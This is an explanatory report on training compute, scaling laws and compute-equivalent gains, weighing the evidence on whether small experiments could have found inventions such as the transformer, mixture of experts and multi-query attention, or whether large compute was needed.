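# Could small-scale experiments have found deep learning's landmark innovations?

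## Training compute, scaling laws and what counts as small

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the network using example data until the outputs improve. Deep learning has driven most of the progress in image recognition, machine translation and language models since about 2012. Nearly all current systems draw on the same few inventions. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, which makes networks of a hundred layers or more trainable. For each element of the input, attention computes how much every other element should count. A transformer is a network that consists mainly of attention and simple processing layers. Adam is an optimizer, which is a rule for adjusting the network's numbers, and it gives each number its own step size.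 Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network to keep them in a workable range. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and run only a few of them on each input.

Researchers disagree about how much computation it took to find these inventions, and how much was necessary. If a few hours on one chip would have been enough to see that each one works, the field is mostly short of ideas, but if their value shows only in very large training runs, progress depends on who has the hardware. Much of this disagreement is about quantities, so this section starts with the units.

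### Counting the arithmetic

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. During training, the computer feeds in examples, measures the network's error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. A language model's examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its task is to predict the next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 1 in 7.

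A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a run is the standard measure of its training compute. For language models there is a handy rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

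The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, which matters when the input is very long. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count should include only the parameters active for a given token. The rule fails for the convolutional networks used in image recognition, which apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture. For older systems of that kind, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates training compute either by counting the operations in a single prediction and scaling up, or by multiplying the hours of chip time by the speed of the chip. It treats these estimates as uncertain by a factor of two either way, which is good enough for comparisons across many powers of ten.

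A more serious gap is that published figures nearly always cover only the final training run. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers often train a system several times to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each update to the model's weights), and that papers often leave these runs out. Counting experiments as well as the final run can even reverse a ranking. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

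### Reference points

In this report, a small-scale experiment means a training run of at most about 10^19 FLOP. That is enough compute to train a language model of some 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 percent of its theoretical peak, so a single H100 could finish a run of 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours.

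The GPT series shows how far this lies below the largest runs. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, gives 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026) notes that these numbers are estimates by Epoch AI, and they are not exact. For GPT-2, Bhatia gives 5 × 10^21, while a comparison in the newsletter Transformer implies about 10^21.

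| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of record-setting systems in 2015, before AlphaGo | 3 × 10^18 | 2 hours |
| Upper limit of a small-scale experiment | 10^19 | 7 hours |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 12.5 hours |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10^21 | 5 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 25 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,700 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 80,000 years |

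Developers train the larger models on many chips at once. OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The table shows that GPT-1, the first model in the series, would almost count as a small experiment today.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Researchers train a range of models, plot the losses and fit a curve. The best-known example comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one in 2022:

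L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The N term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the D term is the loss added by having finite data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those exponents, ten times as many parameters cut the N term by a little more than half, and ten times as much data cuts the D term by a little less than half.

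The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.54 + 0.76, or 2.99, for the seven-hour model, which has 290 million parameters and was trained on 5.8 billion tokens. For GPT-3 it gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or 2.00, so about 30,000 times more compute lowers the loss by about one unit. Most of GPT-3's avoidable loss comes from too little data. The formula predicts that a model of 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute. OpenAI built GPT-3 when an earlier scaling law, since corrected, pointed to larger models and less text.

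If developers always choose the best split between parameters and data, the formula simplifies, and the avoidable loss falls as a fixed power of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of it. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. The exponent depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their transformers, compared with 0.154 for DeepMind's, so exponents are comparable only between methods tested in the same set-up.

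### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an invention is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. The better split between parameters and data, for instance, has a gain of about 3 at GPT-3's scale. This measure is easier to interpret than a reduction in loss, because a reduction of 0.1 means little to anyone who does not know how hard it is to achieve by other means.

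The words "at GPT-3's scale" are doing real work there, and Gundlach and colleagues build them into the definition. They treat the gain as a function f(C): if the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). The function can be flat or it can rise. Suppose one invention halves the compute needed at every scale and leaves the exponent alone, while another also halves it at 10^16 FLOP but raises the exponent from 0.06 to 0.09:

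| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | 10^16 | 10^19 | 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when the exponent stays the same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain when the exponent rises from 0.06 to 0.09 | 2 | 20 | 200 |

A gain is scale-invariant if it stays about the same as compute grows, and scale-dependent if it grows with compute. On the graph, a scale-invariant invention shifts the line sideways and a scale-dependent one tilts it. The two inventions in the table look exactly alike in a test at 10^16 FLOP, so a researcher could tell them apart only by testing at several sizes and comparing slopes.

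Some innovations seem to give a similar efficiency gain at every scale, while others seem to help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the largest of which took minutes to train on an H100. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, the older optimizer, made training about 1.7 times less efficient, and this gap stayed nearly constant as compute increased. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading form of recurrent network before 2017, which reads a sequence one step at a time. The transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Their fitted lines imply an efficiency gain of about 7 times at 10^16 FLOP, 49 times at 10^19 and 340 times at 10^22.

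The last two of those numbers are doubtful, although the evidence that the gain grows with compute is much stronger. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17 FLOP, so everything above that is extrapolation. The extrapolation is also sensitive to the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the innovations they considered gave a combined gain of 3,360 at the compute of a 2023 model. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

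Combining the compute-efficiency gains measured for single inventions also tends to overstate their total effect. Ablations remove or revert a component to measure what it contributes. Separate ablations of four later refinements to the transformer implied a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33. In some cases the gain can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, because the old method levels off and no amount of compute brings it up to the new one. An invention can also matter without saving compute. Some normalization layers and learning-rate schedules, for example, are useful mainly because they keep large training runs from breaking down.

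### Small now and small then

The limit of 10^19 FLOP suits the question of what someone could discover today in an afternoon with one modern chip, but it is a poor guide to what counted as modest when the inventors were working. In data from Sevilla and colleagues, the trend line for record-setting systems rises from 6 × 10^16 FLOP in 2009 to 3 × 10^18 around the end of 2015, so a run of 10^19 FLOP in early 2015 would have been above the line. On a Titan X, a top graphics card of that year with a peak of about 6 × 10^12 operations a second, the run would have taken around seven weeks at the same 40 percent efficiency.

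So a second standard is needed. An experiment is small for its time if it used at most a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of its year. By that measure, the limit in early 2015 was about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in eight seconds. In 2026 it is about 10^24 FLOP, three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the limit keeps rising.

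Around the turn of 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, began a new line of very large training runs. It used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 1,000 times the earlier trend. Counting it abruptly raises the limit for "small for its time" to 4 × 10^18 FLOP, so experiments that had been near the record qualify as small. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the division between ordinary and large-scale systems. For a paper on images or translation from those years, the largest runs in its own field are a fairer comparison.

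An experiment can be small by one of the two standards but not by the other. A run of 10^17 FLOP in 2015 was within a factor of about 30 of the record trend, so it was not small for its time, but an H100 could do it in four minutes. Such a case is evidence that the invention can be found with little compute by present standards, but not that researchers in 2015 could have found it without good hardware.

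### Found with little compute, or findable with little

"Could small experiments have found it?" also combines a historical question, whether the inventors used little compute, with a question of possibility, whether little compute would have been enough. We can answer the historical question from the inventors' papers, and sometimes their recollections, if we separate the compute used to get a promising version working from the compute used to prove it and convince everyone else. A large compute budget in the original paper does not show that the invention needed it, because an inventor at a well-funded laboratory may have used a thousand chips when one would have been enough.

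Answering the second question usually means rerunning the old comparison at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did. This evidence benefits from hindsight, because someone who repeats the experiment today already knows which idea to test and roughly which settings suit it. Those settings can determine the result. For example, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was far worse than Adam for transformers, until later work with better-chosen settings shrank the gap.

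The effect must also be large enough to notice. On the fitted line for transformers, a twofold gain at 10^17 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.15, from roughly 4.3, which is easy to see. SwiGLU, a variant of the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, had a measured gain of 1.17-fold, which lowers the loss by about 0.03 at the same scale. Even when a single chip can run the experiment, a difference that small is easy to miss. Confirming it requires repeated runs from different random starting points, with equally careful tuning on both sides.

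## The view that the largest advances needed large-scale compute

Jack Sanderson and a team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory studied whether restricting chip exports can stop a country from improving its language models. Restrictions would block much of the benefit of new ideas if the best algorithms helped only on big clusters, but far less if better algorithms worked on any hardware. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) concluded that some algorithms do work on any hardware, but that the most important ones help only on big clusters. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate".

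On this view, a handful of inventions account for most of the algorithmic progress in language models, and their benefit grows with training compute. On a small model, they do little or even make it worse, so a researcher with a small budget who tried one would probably drop it. Only a laboratory that can train at the scale where the gain appears would discover its value. Small experiments would still find improvements, but mostly minor ones.

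Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* how small experiments could miss an innovation even if it helps at small scale. A new method has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and first implementations are usually poor. If the true advantage at the scale of the test is 1.5-fold, a few bad settings can wipe it out, whereas hardly any mistake could hide a hundredfold advantage. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even an awful implementation might then beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and somebody would notice. More compute would so partly make up for a lack of research taste. This explanation is easier to believe than the claim that great inventions look useless on small models.

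### Which gains grow with scale

Sanderson and colleagues compare each new method with its predecessor at two levels of compute. They call scale-invariant gains compute-independent and scale-dependent gains compute-dependent. A method is compute-dependent if it does little or does harm at the lower level but helps a lot at the higher one. They don't set a threshold between low and high compute, because the benefit may arrive gradually.

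Their definition counts an invention as scale-dependent if most of its benefit arrives at large scale, but it allows that such inventions "may often be first identified during smaller-scale experiments". An invention can therefore belong to this class even if someone found it on a single chip. The classification may support the claim that confirming such inventions takes large compute, but it doesn't support the claim that finding them does, so Josephson's word "develop" goes beyond it.

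For the size of each gain, the team relied mostly on published results:

| Invention | What it does | Estimated gain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces step-by-step reading with attention | 20–50 | Scale-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Runs only a few of many sub-networks on each token | About 7 | Scale-dependent |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7 | Scale-dependent |
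| Multi-query attention | Makes parallel attention units share their stored data | 1 in training, up to 12 in generating text | Scale-dependent |
| FlashAttention | Reorders the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory | 2–4 | Scale-invariant |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode word order by rotating the vectors that stand for tokens | 1.7 | Scale-invariant |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the signals within each example | 1.67 | Scale-invariant |

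The transformer's range comes from the training compute reported in the 2017 paper that introduced it, which compared translation systems. The smaller of two transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and translated better than a system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 and did slightly better than a system that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. But both of the other systems were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models. This multiplies the compute for a modest improvement in quality. Compared with the best single models in the paper, the transformers needed five to six times less compute and also translated better. The gain at equal quality must therefore be larger than that, but it is unclear by how much.

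Whatever the right number is, these runs are small. An H100 could train the smaller transformer in a little over two hours. Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers for speech at small scale, which they attribute to the overhead of comparing every token with every other. In language modelling, though, Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer well ahead even at 10^16 FLOP. Its advantage grows with compute, but the transformer is a poor example of an invention that looks unpromising in small tests.

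The mixture-of-experts estimate comes from the Switch Transformer, a 2021 Google model that trained about seven times faster than an ordinary transformer with the same compute per token. Sanderson and colleagues also compare DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama took 30.8 million, or 11 times as many. Sanderson and colleagues put less weight on this figure because the two models were trained on different chips and differ in many other algorithms.

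They expect mixture-of-experts models to help most above 10^23 FLOP. In a small model, choosing which sub-networks to run adds overhead, and each sub-network has little capacity to specialize. Later research supports the idea that the gain grows with compute. Forethought cites two scaling studies that both show this growth, though their estimates of the gain differ widely. One found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a gain of 20 at 10^20.

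The numbers for sparse attention are less reliable. Sanderson and colleagues get 4.8 by comparing a sparse model with a rival it matched, and multiplying the ratio of their parameters by the ratio of their times per training step. The rival had about twice as many parameters and took 1.33 units of time per step, against 0.55 for the sparse model. The sparse model is faster partly because it has fewer parameters, so multiplying the ratios counts some of the saving twice. Time per step alone gives a gain of about 2.4, if both models trained for the same number of steps. The upper figure of 7 is an average of two speed-ups for a newer form of sparse attention, 9-fold for making predictions and 6-fold for computing how to change the model's parameters.

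### The 99 percent

Josephson estimates that scale-dependent inventions account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain in compute efficiency. He gives no derivation, but the team's estimates allow a rough check. The training gains of the scale-dependent inventions multiply to between 670 and 2,450, and those of the scale-invariant inventions multiply to between 6 and 11. Comparing the two products directly gives the scale-dependent group a share of 98 percent or more.

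Because these gains multiply, it is better to divide the credit using logarithms. If one invention gives a factor of 100 and another a factor of 10, together they give 1,000, and the first gets two thirds of the credit because it supplies two of the three tenfold steps. By this measure, the scale-dependent inventions get between 73 and 82 percent of the credit. Gundlach and colleagues, who used different methods and a different list of inventions, attribute 88 percent of the logarithmic gain to the transformer and the better split between parameters and data. Scale-dependent inventions therefore do seem to account for most of the known gain, though 99 percent is too high on this measure.

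Forethought uses the projections of Gundlach and colleagues to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With the historical growth, the gain is 21,400-fold. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it is 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer. A researcher who never went above 10^18 FLOP would have missed most of the gain. But nobody would overlook a 155-fold improvement, so these numbers are much stronger evidence that the gains grow with scale than that they look modest in small tests.

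### The tests on small models

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments with nanoGPT, a compact public version of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters on web text, added methods to a baseline model, and measured the compute-equivalent gain. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
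|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The team takes the lower two rows as support for its scheme, because both methods hurt the smaller model and roughly matched the baseline on the larger one. But neither method beat the baseline at either size, so the experiment shows only that their disadvantage shrank in the larger model. The combination in the top row is a bigger problem for the scheme. If those methods are scale-invariant, their gain should have stayed near 3.5, but it fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size.

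Noise or details of the set-up may explain much of this. In the first version of the study, multi-query attention scored 0.91 on a model of about 50 million parameters, compared with 0.67 in the revised version. That difference is almost as large as the difference in scores between the two model sizes.

In the first version, layer normalization alone gave a gain of 2.2 to 2.4, and rotary embeddings gave 1.4 to 1.5. FlashAttention shortened training from 330 to 250 minutes but left the loss unchanged, as expected from a method that does the same calculation in a different order. Nearly all of the combined gain of 3.5 must therefore come from layer normalization and rotary embeddings.

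The range of compute is the larger problem. The model in the first version was trained on about 13 billion tokens, which works out at 4 × 10^18 FLOP. A model of 110 million parameters would need about 9 × 10^18 FLOP to train on the same text, so both would count as small-scale experiments. Runs like these can show that layer normalization helps a small model, but they can't show what happens at 10^23 FLOP. The team left out mixture-of-experts models because its own models were too small. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relies on the literature and that the experiments measured only training loss.

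Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made two objections to the first version. One was that the experiments included only one method the team had classed as scale-dependent, multi-query attention, so the results could hardly support a general claim about such methods. The revised version partly addresses this by adding sparse attention.

His other objection is harder to answer. Multi-query attention was meant to speed up text generation, not to reduce training loss. A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head stores two vectors for every token so far. To generate the next token, the model has to fetch all of these vectors from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of vectors, so a model with eight heads has an eighth as many to store and fetch.

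Sanderson and colleagues themselves report that in the original 2019 tests, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while translation quality stayed about the same. A small model was therefore enough to show a twelvefold gain in speed, which the method was designed to improve. Greenblatt adds that anyone could have predicted the benefit for large models from first principles. The number of heads, the length of the text and the size of the vectors determine the memory saving, so an engineer can calculate it without training a model.

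Much the same is true of sparse attention, which is designed for long texts. The models in the first version read only 512 tokens at a time, and sparse attention saves little computation at that length. The revised version estimates compute by multiplying active parameters by training steps, so its estimates omit any savings in attention computation. A method that saves attention computation but makes the loss slightly worse will therefore always score below 1. The two lower rows of the table mostly show that these methods reduce quality only slightly. They don't show how much compute either method saves at scale.

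### What a leading laboratory calls small

Josephson also has an argument that doesn't depend on these experiments. It responds to Tom Davidson, who argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that researchers may not need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and might instead extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller share of a laboratory's compute. Davidson points out that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed, and in his view it has not.

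Josephson calls this a fair point but thinks it doesn't account for how much the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading laboratory may call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Running a hundred H100s for a week takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 1/900 of GPT-4's training compute but 2,400 times the limit of 10^19 FLOP for a small-scale experiment. Josephson suspects that runs of this size, together with researchers' judgement, are enough to identify promising scale-dependent inventions. If so, the big laboratories keep an advantage even when they rarely experiment at the frontier, because few others can afford to search at this scale.

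Both can be right, because Davidson means the size of experiments relative to the largest runs and Josephson means their absolute size. Over the past decade the relative size could fall while the absolute size rose, because the largest runs grew so quickly. The steady progress of those years is good evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't essential. It is little evidence about whether 10^19 FLOP would have been enough, since the leading laboratories never had to work within that limit. Josephson's reply also weakens his claim, which now requires only that finding the inventions took runs large enough for the trend to show, rather than frontier runs.

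There is some evidence that the compute used to develop innovations has been rising. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute that went into 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the amount doubled every year. That fits Josephson's account of growing experiments, though it is far slower than the roughly fivefold yearly growth of the largest language model runs. Over five years, doubling gives a factor of 32 and fivefold growth a factor of about 3,000. The increase may also reflect how much compute developers had available more than how much the inventions required. Barnett concluded from the same data that limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own.

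## The view that small experiments were enough

In his reply to Josephson, Greenblatt faulted the experiments and also offered a different history, in which the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all began at what he calls tiny scale. By that he means about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly an hour on an H100, though a run of that size takes about seven hours at normal efficiency. The largest training runs of 2025 used about ten million times more compute.

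Greenblatt's compute figure is also a little low. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for training its larger model. For comparison, it lists a mixture-of-experts translation system at an estimated 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP for English to German and 1.2 × 10^20 for English to French. The English-to-French figure is twelve times Greenblatt's, though an H100 could still finish that training in three and a half days.

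Greenblatt thinks the inventors first saw their ideas working with perhaps 5 to 100 times less compute than the published runs, which would mean 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP. He reasons that the 10^19 figure is for the final runs in each paper, which mainly served to verify an improvement the inventors had already noticed. He offers this as a guess and cites no laboratory records.

The transformer paper gives him some support. The smaller of its two main models used a seventh of the larger one's compute and beat every earlier system at translating English to German. On English to French, which had eight times as much training text, the smaller model scored below four earlier systems that had each used 30 to 45 times its compute. Only the larger model beat every earlier system there. The smaller model's results alone would have been a good reason to continue, even though it trailed in French.

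### Predicting a benefit that has not arrived

Much of the dispute is about what a small experiment has to show. Sanderson and colleagues sorted methods by whether they help at low compute. Greenblatt asks whether researchers can find methods that work at large scale using mostly small experiments. Researchers could still discover a method that does nothing for a small model, or even harms it, if the trend with scale is clear enough.

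Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.5 at 10^16 FLOP, meaning it needs twice as much compute as the old method to perform as well. At 10^17 the gain is 0.8 and at 10^18 it is about 1.3. The gain is growing 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and if that continues it will reach 34 at 10^25. Training the old and new methods at all three sizes would take one H100 about an hour and a half. But the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate beyond 10^18. If it were 1.4-fold instead of 1.6-fold, the gain at 10^25 would be 13, and if growth stopped, the gain would stay at 1.3.

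Researchers didn't need such a forecast for the transformer, because it was already well ahead of the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP. Greenblatt says the transformer's advantage at very small scale is well known, and that he isn't sure the same is true of mixture-of-experts models.

Another commenter under Josephson's article pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute. This is good evidence that trends can hold over a wide range of compute, but weaker evidence for Greenblatt's thesis, because a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is still about 2,000 times the limit for a small-scale experiment. OpenAI was also forecasting the performance of one recipe it had already chosen, whereas choosing between two recipes requires forecasting the difference between them.

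### Two graphics cards

Ilya Sutskever bases his argument on the hardware the inventors used. He co-developed AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI and the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that research can stall for lack of ideas or for lack of the compute and engineering to carry them out. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks researchers now have enough compute that it is no longer obviously the problem, and that there are more AI companies than ideas.

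"AlexNet was built on two GPUs," he said, and "The transformer was built on 8 to 64 GPUs." GPUs are the graphics chips that researchers use for training. He estimated that 64 GPUs from 2017 would equal about two of today's. He concluded that research needs some compute, but "it's far from obvious that you need the absolutely largest amount of compute ...".

Sutskever understates his own case because his numbers for the transformer are too high. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight P100 chips, and they don't mention 64. Barnett rates those eight chips at 85 trillion operations a second, against about 1,000 trillion for a single H100, so even 64 P100s would amount to about two thirds of one H100.

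He is also right about AlexNet's hardware. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported training it for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. Each card could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^12 operations a second, so the run used at most about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 would need a little over an hour to do the same computation.

But two GPUs were a lot in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called AlexNet one of the largest convolutional networks to date, and said that its size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long they were willing to wait. They expected better results simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Even if the GPUs ran at a quarter of their peak speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which is on the trend line for record-setting systems of that year. AlexNet is a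 small-scale experiment only by today's standards. Its history also resembles Sutskever's account of the 1990s, in that researchers had been working on convolutional networks since 1989 but it took much more compute to win the field over.

The type of artificial neuron used in AlexNet is a better example, because a small experiment was enough to show its advantage. It outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, whereas neurons in older networks used a smooth S-shaped curve. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two types in a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network with the new neurons reached 25 percent training error six times faster. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older neurons.

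### The fruit fly of deep learning

Biologists worked out much of genetics on peas, moulds and fruit flies, which breed quickly and cost almost nothing to keep. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) argued that MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, plays the same role in deep learning. Training a good classifier on MNIST takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute, so a researcher can test and revise an idea many times in an afternoon.

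Greydanus lists five inventions that began as MNIST experiments:

- dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them
- the Adam optimizer
- convolutional networks
- generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it
- variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data into a short code and to generate new examples from such codes

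The 1989 paper that Greydanus cites for convolutional networks used handwritten zip codes, not MNIST, for which he cites a 1998 paper. His point still holds, because the zip codes were also small images of digits. Dropout shows how quickly an idea could move from small experiments to large ones. It was still new when Krizhevsky and colleagues used it in AlexNet. Without it, the network overfitted substantially, learning its training images too closely to do well on new ones.

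Greydanus says that MNIST has become a poor small-scale test. A simple linear classifier gets 94 percent of the digits right, while a plain neural network and a convolutional network both get more than 99 percent. Comparing the last two on MNIST would show almost no difference, even though the convolutional design was one of the most important advances in image recognition.

To fix this, Greydanus made the task smaller and harder. His dataset, MNIST-1D, has only 4,000 training examples, each a sequence of 40 numbers. He generates each sequence by shifting and stretching one of ten digit-like patterns and distorting it with noise. The linear classifier now gets 32 percent right, the plain network 68 percent and the convolutional network 94 percent. To test why the convolutional network did best, he scrambled the order of the 40 numbers. Its accuracy fell to 56 percent while the plain network's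 stayed at 68 percent, as one would expect if the convolutional network's advantage comes from using the order of neighbouring points. So a dataset with examples a twentieth of the size separated the methods much better than MNIST did. However, Greydanus knew which differences it should reveal when he designed it, and a researcher testing a new idea wouldn't know that.

Greydanus also reports a case where success on the small task didn't carry over. He had a computer learn the shape of a network's activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each neuron. The learned function clearly beat the standard ones on MNIST-1D, but in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ranked in the middle by final test loss. Those datasets are still tiny, so the advantage disappeared far below frontier scale. Greydanus suspects that learning the function on larger models would have produced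 a better one, but he didn't test this.

He says he isn't arguing against large-scale research, which he thinks has proven its worth. He wants small experiments to guide the large ones, as work on fly and yeast genomes helped guide the Human Genome Project.

### The ideas that failed

Greenblatt, Sutskever and Greydanus all argue from inventions that succeeded. Their examples show that good ideas can pass small tests, but not how many bad ideas pass them too. We would need to know both to judge whether small tests were enough.

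Patel put roughly this objection to Sutskever. He said the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people built on it because others validated it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would tell the next transformer from a brittle one without the compute of the biggest laboratories. Sutskever answered mainly that SSI has plenty of compute, since it had raised $3 billion and its rivals spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers and building products. This may be a good defence of SSI, but it is little evidence about small experiments, because SSI's budget is so large. At two dollars an hour for an H100, a tenth of the $3 billion would pay for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 million runs at the small-scale limit.

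The difficulty depends on how rare good ideas are. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer and was lead author on the papers that introduced multi-query attention and the modern mixture-of-experts layer. In a February 2025 interview with Patel, he said that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2 percent chance of working. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 ideas are good. Suppose a small test passes 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 18 good ideas and 98 bad ones pass, so fewer than one in six of the ideas that pass are good. For nine in ten to be good, the test could pass only about 0.2 percent of the bad ideas.

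The 90 and 10 percent are made up. The historical cases suggest that the first number is fairly high for major inventions, but they provide no evidence about the second. The example shows that an unreliable test can be very useful, because researchers have to examine 116 ideas instead of 1,000 in the next, more expensive round.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a similar process in the same interview. Researchers test many ideas at small scale, try the promising ones at medium scale, and take the survivors into larger experiments before settling on a final recipe. He would like to vet 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale. Those tests would use as much compute as 100 full runs if he meant a thousandth of the compute, but only a tenth of one full run if he meant a thousandth of both the parameters and the data, since each test would then take a millionth of the compute.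 Shazeer thinks that researchers' wish to run everything at maximum scale is "a human problem". But he also says that experiments at the largest scale don't get faster, and that a team still has to run one and work out why it did or didn't succeed.

Barnett's broader data have the same gap. He found that about half of his 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, which is at least 100 times the small-scale limit. But his method counts only the experiments that researchers published when they introduced a successful innovation, so it leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the innovation in bigger models.

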